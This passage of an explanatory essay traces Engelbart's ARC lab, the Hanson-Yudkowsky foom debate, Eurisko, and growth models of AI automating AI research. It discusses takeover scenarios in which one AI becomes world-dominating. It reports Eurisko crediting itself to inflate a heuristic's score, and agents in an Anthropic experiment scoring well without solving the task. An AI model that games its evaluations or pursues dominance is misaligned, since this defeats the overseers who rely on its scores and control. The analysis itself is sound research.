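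### Simpler mail and easier computers

NLS mail was more powerful than any other mail on the network. A message could be a whole document, with links to passages in earlier ones, and the sender did not need to know which computer the recipient used. But both sender and recipient needed access to the machine that held the Journal. According to Bardini and Friedewald, Engelbart imagined the NIC as the centre of communication for the whole network, so he saw no need for a program that carried messages from one computer to another.

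Most people didn't need these features for their messages. Two researchers at different universities could arrange a meeting by writing a few lines in the simple mail programs on their own computers. To do the same through NLS, both would have had to connect to ARC's machine and learn NLS's commands. NLS also responded slowly over the networks of the time, and many people who wanted the NIC's information turned to cruder but faster tools.

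But when Bair asked the staff in Rome to record how they communicated, his form had categories for NLS messages and the Journal, so Bardini and Friedewald go too far in writing that neither ever had any exposure outside ARC.

Engelbart remembered a different obstacle. He said the ARPANET grew so quickly that the NIC had to cut back the services he had planned, including an up-to-date handbook that the network's researchers would write together. This could well be true too. Fast growth made personal training and support harder to provide, and a system that was hard to learn needed more of both.

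Fong writes that PARC's designers assumed people cared more about getting their work done than about the computer, so they tried to make the machine as invisible as possible. The Alto, a single-user computer that PARC completed in 1973, showed documents and folders as pictures that users could point at with a mouse, so they didn't have to memorise many keystrokes. One of the Alto's word processors introduced the labels "cut" and "paste" for moving text.

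Ease of use was not enough to sell a computer either. An Alto cost over $16,000 to build, and the commercial version that Xerox introduced in 1981 failed. The ideas reached the public through other companies. Steve Jobs of Apple saw the Alto in December 1979, Apple released the Macintosh in 1984, and Microsoft followed with Windows in 1985. PARC had also tried to build its own version of NLS, called POLOS. When that failed, PARC dropped the links between documents and much of the emphasis on working together.

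### The end of the money

ARC was expensive at its height. *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Evans, 1969) gives the value of one ARPA contract as $1,515,222 for two years from April 1968. Engelbart lost his strongest supporter at ARPA when Taylor left in 1969, and the agency was also changing what it would fund.

The sources give different dates for the end of ARPA's support. Bardini and Friedewald write that it ended in 1974, while Fong writes that it continued until 1975. Engelbart wrote that ARPA and the Air Force provided significant support until 1977, but that from 1974 more and more of it was for applications other organisations wanted. He said his own research "virtually stopped".

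His version fits the staff numbers best. He put the staff at about 45 in 1976, which would be odd for a laboratory that had lost its main sponsor two years earlier. ARC could apparently still find money, but no longer for improving how it worked. A bootstrapping team needs to spend part of its budget on itself, and a client paying for a particular product has little reason to allow that.

SRI had its own difficulties with ARC. Engelbart compared SRI's other science and engineering laboratories to a farmers' market, because small groups of researchers formed and re-formed around short projects. ARC was one large team with a single long-term goal, a growing software system and paying customers. In 1977 SRI decided that the work belonged in a company and sold it to Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

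Tymshare renamed the system Augment and marketed it for office work. Christina Engelbart writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a biography of her father, that the company cut the work on bootstrapping and on organisations, and the group of expert users he had been building up. Douglas Engelbart later described his position there as sitting in a corner and becoming invisible, according to *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025), an engineer's article on the device and its history.

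### Competing explanations

Bardini and Friedewald blame ARC's failure to understand new users. ARC had succeeded by building for people like its own programmers. Each later stage required it to serve people with different needs, but it put its effort into spreading NLS instead of meeting those needs. The laboratory had organised itself around one man's crusade, which made it almost impossible to change, and it was also falling apart internally. Watson's memos support the first part of this explanation very well.

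Their account of the internal collapse is weaker because it relies on a partly fictional story at the crucial point. The Journal shows that in May 1972 one of the PODs began looking into Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a commercial self-awareness course with intense group sessions. Bass came back enthusiastic, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for any staff who wanted to go. He later sat on EST's board for a while. But the Journal has no entries about what happened next.

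To fill the gap, Bardini and Friedewald turn to Jacques Vallée's 1982 book *The Network Revolution*, which tells the story with changed names. In Vallée's version, the people who have taken the course pressure everyone else to join them, and the laboratory splits. They interpret this story using the French thinker René Girard's theory of scapegoats, with Engelbart as a prophet who becomes a victim. Bardini and Friedewald accept that Vallée may exaggerate, but argue that the exaggeration makes his account the best one for understanding the episode.

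That is a poor reason to trust Vallée's account, because an exaggerated story may convey how people felt but can't establish who left because of EST or what work stopped. Vallée stood by his account in a 1996 interview, and other former staff remembered the episode vividly, so the episode probably did real harm to relations within the laboratory. Bardini had already told much of this history in a 2000 book, *Bootstrapping*. The software designer Mark Bernstein (2024) praised the book for trying to explain the collapse as well as the glory days. He was uncomfortable with its reliance on a thinly disguised novel, though he noted that the group's own electronic records reinforced it.

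Bardini and Friedewald also report that some of PARC's leading researchers took the EST course, which counts against EST as a main cause. Alan Kay, one of the best known of them, thought that the free and slightly crazy atmosphere of the Bay Area had helped PARC to innovate. Similar habits may have done less damage at PARC because it had steady money from Xerox, and ARC had no such support.

Engelbart said he did not understand what had happened. He listed seven parties, including his staff, his sponsors, his clients and SRI's managers, and was fairly sure they had all expected different things. He also thought the market had not been ready, but he refused to blame it, since nobody is obliged to buy what they don't yet want. He saw "only one candidate" left to blame, and that was himself.

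His staff blamed him too, for somewhat different reasons. In November 1973 Donald Wallace, a programmer, wrote a memo suggesting that Engelbart was deliberately keeping everyone confused and frustrated to produce a breakthrough, and that the staff were his laboratory animals. Bardini and Friedewald read the memo as a renewal of faith in the project, but it could just as easily be a joke. Wallace later complained that Engelbart did not share credit. Christina Engelbart records that Engelbart did say at some point that many of ARC's inventions came from the staff, who "deserve more recognition".

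The order of events helps to separate these causes. English and Rulifson left before the PODs began, so neither the PODs nor EST can explain why ARC lost its most experienced builders. The conflict between research and service was open by 1972, two years before ARPA's funding changed. The laboratory was therefore already in difficulty when the funding changed, and that difficulty may have partly caused the change, since ARC's relations with ARPA were tense by early 1972.

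Bardini and Friedewald's explanation implies that the laboratory might have survived if it had paid better attention to its users, but it is less clear that the bootstrapping loop would have. Network users wanted simple mail and a reliable library. If ARC had concentrated on those, it would have had happier clients and probably a longer life, but neither product would have done much to help ARC build its next system faster. Engelbart needed users who would practice with the tools and help develop them, and there were few.

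### Whether ARC failed

Bardini and Friedewald use the word "failure" in their subtitle and soften it to "relative failure" in their conclusion. ARC was a great success as a research laboratory, since few groups of its size have produced so much that people still use. NLS did worse as a product, though Augment kept a modest number of users in government and industry for many years.

Bootstrapping itself is harder to judge. The team completed several rounds of the loop, so the strategy worked for a while. It did not produce the widening community of tool-builders that Engelbart wanted, and no one has shown that it made ARC improve at a growing rate. Clients were choosing the work after 1974, so "interrupted" might be a fairer word than "failed" for those years. But the interruption doesn't explain why ARC was not already far ahead of everyone else by then, after a decade of funding.

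The parts of Engelbart's system that spread were those people could use without adopting the rest. The mouse needed almost no training and worked with anyone's software, and billions of people have since used one. Engelbart also invented the keyset and showed it in the same famous demonstration, and PARC made an almost identical copy for the Alto. But the keyset took hours of practice, and people had much less reason to practice on a computer that showed its commands on the screen.

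## The 2008 debate on why Engelbart's loop did not accelerate

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what Engelbart's record implied for machines that improve themselves. Hanson taught at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They took turns posting on a shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff, in which a single AI goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. According to a summary in the book, Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1% and Yudkowsky at more than 10%.

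### UberTool and its closest real case

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own developers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. He later listed these as the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

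The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. But Engelbart had seen before almost anyone else that computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson reasoned that if a small group with a head start could pull away from everyone else, Engelbart's should have had a decent chance. But the team's tools did not seem to make it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

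Hanson thought an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that letting Engelbart travel forward in time to see a modern computer would have made much difference. He then asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to succeed in the same way.

This is a fair challenge, but ARC tested only half of the UberTool plan. It used its own tools to build better ones, but it also shared them, had clients to serve, and ran short of money. ARC's record is good evidence that clever tools don't automatically put a small team far ahead, though it is weaker evidence about a secretive, well-funded company with no clients.

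Such companies now exist, at least in ambition. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes one called Recursive, whose website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

### The part of thinking that tools don't reach

Yudkowsky replied about two weeks later in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He makes three claims there, and the one about hidden labour is the most original.

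Engelbart had praised being able to rearrange text on a screen instead of retyping it. Yudkowsky agreed this was a real improvement, but asked readers to suppose that Engelbart had overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. Most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does in ways the writer cannot observe. A tool that Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive.

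Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that most of an office worker's gain was irrelevant because it did not go into making better tools. For example, a clerk who sends out twice as many invoices does not help build a better computer.

The factor of ten was only a supposition, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. Licklider's record of his own working day is evidence against it, since he spent most of his "thinking" time on preparation that a computer could help with. A tenth is probably too low for programmers, because NLS let those at ARC change and test code in the running system as well as edit text.

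Yudkowsky's claim is stronger against Engelbart's larger hope, that handling symbols better would lead people to better concepts, and then to even better tools. Nothing in ARC's history shows that NLS made anyone more inventive. Engelbart still had to decide what to build, and Bill English had to work out how.

Yudkowsky thought that no software then in existence could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably mean rewiring the user's brain. Developers can do roughly the equivalent to an AI system by retraining it, which can change how it produces ideas as well as how fast it writes.

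But it may not improve every ability equally. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades but are easy to check and need few new ideas. If AI sped up only these tasks, the rest of a laboratory's work would become the bottleneck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly cautions that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

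### Gains that shrink from round to round

Yudkowsky's second claim was that Engelbart's gains died out. He took the idea of k from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and k is the average number that do. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile. With 57 layers in place and the control rods far enough out, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The reaction fades whenever k is below 1, so it would have faded at 0.9994.

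For a team that builds its own tools, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that the first round adds 50 percentage points to the team's original productivity. The next rounds add 10, 2 and 0.4 points, and so on. The total is the first gain divided by (1 − k):

50 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 62.5 points

The team can never pass that total, however many rounds it completes. With k at 1 or above, the total has no limit.

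In Yudkowsky's own example, the gains shrink even faster. A 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%, for a total of about 61 points. He wrote that this would not let anyone win against an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. He did a similar calculation for an optimising compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every improvement available to it. A faster copy can try more of them, so unlike an ordinary compiler, it gains from a second round of optimising itself. But if the first round makes it 20% faster, the next two bring the total only to 24% and 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%.

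He concluded that Engelbart's k was "way less than 1". That is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured k at ARC, and the outcome alone cannot establish it. Suppose ARC completed five rounds of improvement in ten years, and the first raised its productivity by 50% of the starting level. It would have ended up about 1.6 times as productive as it began if k was 0.2, three times if k was 0.9, and four times if k was 1.1. An outsider looking at a team of 30 in 1974 could easily have missed the difference between three and four times, even though the gains would be shrinking each round in one case and growing in the other.

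Fermi could detect a k of 1.0006 because each round of his reaction was so short. At that value, the reaction takes more than 1,100 rounds to double, which his pile completed in two minutes. A laboratory that completed one round a year would need over a thousand years for the same doubling. ARC's history therefore rules out a k far above 1, but not one slightly above it.

The same arithmetic applies to AI, but it does not give the value of k. AI systems may complete rounds much faster than ARC did, so a k above or below 1 would show up sooner.

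Yudkowsky also proposed testing the strength of a loop by changing the product that feeds back into the process and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years in the future. Chip performance was doubling about every 18 months, and he guessed that this would become 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. Computers helped the engineers design new computers, but they were not what limited the engineers' progress.

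Yudkowsky contrasted this with engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. If those chips double in speed, the engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months instead of 18, and the one after that four and a half. He said that this was not a realistic forecast and that physical limits would eventually stop the process. Engelbart, he said, "wasn't running on his own chips". AI researchers do run on chips, and faster chips would let them work faster or in greater numbers, but the people who check their results would not speed up.

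Hanson objected that Yudkowsky never said how large an effect had to be to count as strong. He also found the model too stark. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up while diminishing returns hold them back, which usually produces steady exponential growth.

### Progress that comes from outside

The third claim is that improving a team's own work helps little if the team produces only a small share of the progress it uses. If it produces 1% of that progress, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought this gain would be too small to notice, since companies and universities routinely slow their scientists down by far more. In a later post he pointed out that someone building better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and cannot improve either.

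ARC depended on others for its computers and for the network, and 1% may overstate its share of all progress in computing. But it wrote much of the software it used every day, including the tool for writing its compilers, so its share of that software was many times higher. In any case, Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart would have failed even with his own chip factory and power station, because the gain from using computers to make computers was too small to keep k above 1.

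The claim applies more clearly to AI companies. They can retrain their models, but they still need chips, electricity, data and staff. But they produce much more than 1% of the progress they use. If half of a company's progress came from its own research and half from better chips designed elsewhere, a 50% improvement in its research would speed up its overall progress by 25%.

AI could also change the number of brains on each side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that each leading AI laboratory's effective workforce, counting AI systems as workers, would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. A laboratory that size would be harder to outnumber. But the forecast applies to all the leading laboratories, so none would necessarily gain an advantage over the others.

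*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) extends the argument about outside inputs by modelling an AI that tries to get better at prediction. It finds that the barriers to improvement are too high for the AI to set off an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone. The AI would first need faster hardware and better data, and its surroundings would partly determine how easily it could get them. The result covers only one task and one idealised way of reasoning, so it doesn't show that better algorithms bring little in practice.

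### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

If human learning and human brains were all that held Engelbart back, a self-improving program should have done better. Yudkowsky discussed one, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Lenat gave AM 115 basic concepts about sets (collections of objects) and several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb for exploring ideas). One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept. Another was to study extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define silly concepts, such as numbers that were both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

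Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic AM had gone on to discover. He built Eurisko so that it could also alter its heuristics, including the ones for altering heuristics. At first this hardly worked. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that random changes to the code of a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one. AM had avoided this problem by luck, because it stored mathematical ideas in LISP, a programming language so close to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another sensible idea.

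Lenat solved this with a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small change was usually meaningful. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) considered this close link between form and meaning necessary for programs of this kind. The improvement that started the loop therefore came from a person. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

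Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. It simulated some 10,000 battles between its own designs and settled on a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, while most opponents built about 20 agile ones. It won the 1981 national tournament easily, and won again the next year under new rules. Lenat left it running each night and in the morning encouraged its promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

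During one run, Lenat noticed that the value Eurisko assigned to a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic did nothing useful, but it was finding the most valuable concepts in the system and entering its own name as their creator. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment were more capable than Eurisko, and they also found ways to score well without solving the problem.

Yudkowsky considered Eurisko more recursive than either people or natural selection, but its progress also stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. Lenat thought programs knew too little to learn quickly, and went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible, but Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of Cyc's knowledge as fake.

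The precise figures for a decline come from AM, so it is harder to say how Eurisko stalled. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code for both programs has turned up in a public archive of Stanford files, so researchers may be able to find out. Eurisko shows that giving a program access to its own rules is not enough to sustain improvement. But it is a poor guide to how far today's systems could go, because they can write working code and Eurisko mostly could not.

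### One team or the whole industry

Hanson argued that economists should expect any one team or program to stall, because innovations in one place depend on advances everywhere else and competitors copy whatever leaks out. In a 2010 post, he compared a mind to a city. He wrote that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly outdoes all others, because a good city depends on getting countless details right. Even 20 deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it only about a million times better, which he thought was nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

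Some readers objected that both men were looking at too small a loop. Engelbart's team may have stayed small, but the computer industry as a whole spent the next decades using computers to build better computers. These readers saw the internet and the search engine as a successful UberTool.

Yudkowsky accepted that computer mice did take over the world, but wrote that they did so in a "broad slow cascade" that blended into ordinary economic growth. He wanted to reserve "foom" for changes that are very fast relative to the people living through them. He also doubted that better computers were the main reason chips kept improving, and suggested that Intel might simply have spent whatever it took to reach the next doubling.

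The objection is still a good one because it explains how Engelbart's ideas could feed a successful loop without making his own laboratory dominant, which is close to Hanson's view. It also suggests that people looking for one runaway AI company could miss rapid improvement shared among many. Hanson agreed that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly. Yudkowsky replied that this would be little comfort to humans if the AIs as a group left them behind.

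### What they conceded and what they maintained

During the debate, Yudkowsky retracted his claim that economists do not ask where discoveries come from, after Hanson and a reader pointed him to research on the subject. He also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it.

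In 2011, after an in-person debate, Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an innovation powerful enough to take an AI from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. Two years later he granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But he wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the past few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. Yudkowsky complained that this kind of argument depends on which past events one chooses to compare with AI. In *New report* (2013), he announced a longer paper and hoped that economists would work on the problems it left open. Neither man withdrew his explanation of Engelbart's case.

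*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites the 2008 debate in a survey of objections to rapid self-improvement, including diminishing returns and the difficulty of evaluating each change.

Later AI systems do not closely match either man's expectations. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right design, and he took hand-entered knowledge seriously as an alternative. Language models get most of their knowledge from raw text, so he was wrong about the method. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a person, which would let a small project improve it with few outside resources. Language models need vast amounts of both, so their developers depend on the rest of the economy, as Hanson expected.

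## Growth models of AI improving AI

AI can speed up its own development only if each improvement enables enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A developer puts more computing power or better algorithms into an AI system, the system does more or better thinking, and some of that thinking goes into designing its successor. He thought Good's intelligence explosion depended on the size of these returns, which hardly anyone had tried to work out formally.

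If returns are low, every gain in performance requires far more computing power than the last. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would get only slightly more done than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people. If returns are about as good as in the rest of the economy, AI would raise economic growth gradually as it did more of the world's thinking. If returns are much higher, one AI system could improve enormously in a short time by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers.

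Yudkowsky argued for high returns, partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this argument was "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection may be a poor guide to engineering. More usefully, he proposed that each side write down the return curve it believed in, so that historical data could rule some out. Economists have since started to do this for AI research.

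### A loop with only AI researchers

The simplest models assume that AI can already do every research task and that the number of chips is fixed. Any acceleration then has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the idea with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory knows enough to halve the computing power each AI needs, so the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling needs 50% more papers than the one before, any number of doublings fits into eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months. Progress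 speeds up only if the work needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time.

The general version has two quantities. S is software efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. E is cumulative research effort, all the work that researchers have ever done in the field. Two assumptions connect them:

1. S grows in proportion to E to the power r, so when E doubles, S doubles r times.
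2. Research effort per month is proportional to S, because twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

From the first assumption, the percentage growth rate of S is r times that of E. From the second, the growth rate of E is proportional to S ÷ E. Since E is proportional to S^(1/r), the growth rate of S is proportional to:

S ÷ S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r).

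If r is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 12% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, any number of doublings would fit into a little over nine months. No real system can improve without limit, so the model must break down before then.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve more than 30-fold in the first year, but only about fourfold in the second. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

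Like k, r has a threshold at 1. A k below 1 caps the total gain, whereas with an r below 1 the total can still grow without limit, but further gains take longer and longer to arrive.

A doubling of S also doesn't necessarily mean twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra capability would then have to account for the remaining factor of 250, and capability is much harder to measure than numbers or speed. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

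### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is about 1.07 (0.92 ÷ 0.86). The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52, which includes both a rapid slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

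Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's comparison gives Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates as 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for chess programs as 0.8. Eth and Davidson also report 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, but its range starts at 1.07, only slightly above 1.

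Efficiency growth is the weakest part of these calculations. Tadepalli combined four measures of it:

- The cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months.
- For image recognition, it halved about every nine months.
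- Improvements to language models that help equally at every scale added only about 9% a year.

The highest of these rates is more than ten times the lowest. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would have removed 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs together.

Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of research effort. Ten people working for a month may achieve less than one person working for ten months, because they may duplicate one another's work. Eth and Davidson say that allowing for this would bring the growth path closer to a steady exponential, whether r is above or below 1.

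They also point out that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. This matters because a large speed-up can require many doublings of S. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it. In the simple model above, that takes about seven doublings of S at an r of 1.9 but about 20 at 1.2, by which time software would be a million times as efficient.

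Nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement is possible. Eth and Davidson compared AI training with a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs by adulthood. The largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as much, so there was probably room for a large improvement. Matching the brain's efficiency would still fall far short of a millionfold gain, but the brain isn't necessarily the limit.

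### When AI does only part of the research

While people still do much of the research, doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this earlier stage. It multiplies r by how much gains in software efficiency raise AI's capabilities, and by how much those capabilities raise research effort. Progress accelerates without any outside help only if the product is above 1.

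They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points. They put r at about 1, because efficiency, staff and computing power have all been roughly tripling each year. Research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency does, or the next doubling will take longer. This requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%.

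They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, even if they accept a survey in which engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, a number that is probably too high. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The loop was therefore still below the threshold in September 2026, and AI progress depended on hiring more people and buying more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

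### Computing power and time for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI gave a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

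How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the inputs work like flour and eggs in a fixed recipe, and extra flour without extra eggs makes no more cake. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for thinking and computing power in AI research, and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the first version, more thinking can largely make up for scarce computing power. In the second, which accounts for the need to scale experiments with the largest models, σ is close to zero. The data on wages and research computing were limited. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which described the findings as inconclusive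 in its paper.

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But if a useful experiment has to be at least a hundredth the size of the newest model, and the laboratory uses its efficiency gains to make that model bigger, each experiment will still need the same share of the laboratory's chips, however efficient the software becomes.

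The history of language models gives some support to the pessimists. Tadepalli cites a study in which efficiency improved nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If only the factor of 2.6 counted, r would be about 0.1. That is probably too low, because a laboratory with many chips can still look for methods that work well at its current scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because computing power was growing so quickly, in which case they might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

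Eth and Davidson put r at 1 to 4 before considering this problem and 0.5 to 2 afterwards. They put the probability that software progress alone would keep accelerating after full automation at 30% to 60%. An experiment could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. They also suggest a much cheaper option, which is to ask managers what they could achieve with twice as much of each.

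Assuming a fixed number of chips is also pessimistic, since a company with better AI can earn or raise more money and buy more chips. Engelbart's ARC had no such loop, because better tools did not bring it more money for its own research.

Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can last three months or more. Such delays can greatly slow a feedback loop. The reaction in Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same multiplication factor k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

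A laboratory whose training runs each take two months can complete only six a year. It could use some of its efficiency gains to make the runs shorter. If each run after the first took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. The laboratory could also improve a model between runs, for example by giving it better tools or a short period of extra training, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

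### The work that people still have to do

Amdahl's law, which already limits how much laboratories gain from AI-written code that people must review, has a simple formula. If people must still do a share p of the original work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ s)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and people must still do ten days of the work. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, its part takes nine days and the whole project takes 19, a speedup of 5.3. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days, a speedup of 9.2. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speedup cannot exceed tenfold. If AI could also do half of the remaining human work, the limit would rise to twentyfold.

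The same limit applies to a large laboratory with many projects. Once AI does 90% of the work, all the staff can move to the remaining 10%, which then gets ten times as much human effort. Eth and Davidson give the example of 95% automation, where the last 5% would get 20 times as much. This assumes that the staff are good at the remaining work. A programmer who wrote training code may not be much help in deciding what the laboratory should study.

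The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks in such a process "weak links". How much they limit the whole process again depends on σ, which here measures substitution between tasks. The tenfold limit assumes that σ is zero, so that every task is needed in a fixed amount. In practice, a laboratory short of people with good judgment could run many more experiments and spend less time choosing among them. With a σ of 0.61, the central value used by Tadepalli, the limit at 10% human work rises from tenfold to about 370-fold. But that value comes from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured σ inside an AI laboratory.

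The human share of the work can also keep shrinking. Tadepalli estimated how quickly this could happen, using the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023, with slightly under half of the growth due to software. Each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. One doubling would cut a 10% share to about 4%, for example, which would raise the limit on speedup under Amdahl's law from tenfold to about 25-fold.

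This assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is doubtful for research judgment. Deciding whether to trust a surprising result may take an experienced researcher ten minutes, yet it could still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, a small amount of human work could remain well after AI has taken over much longer tasks.

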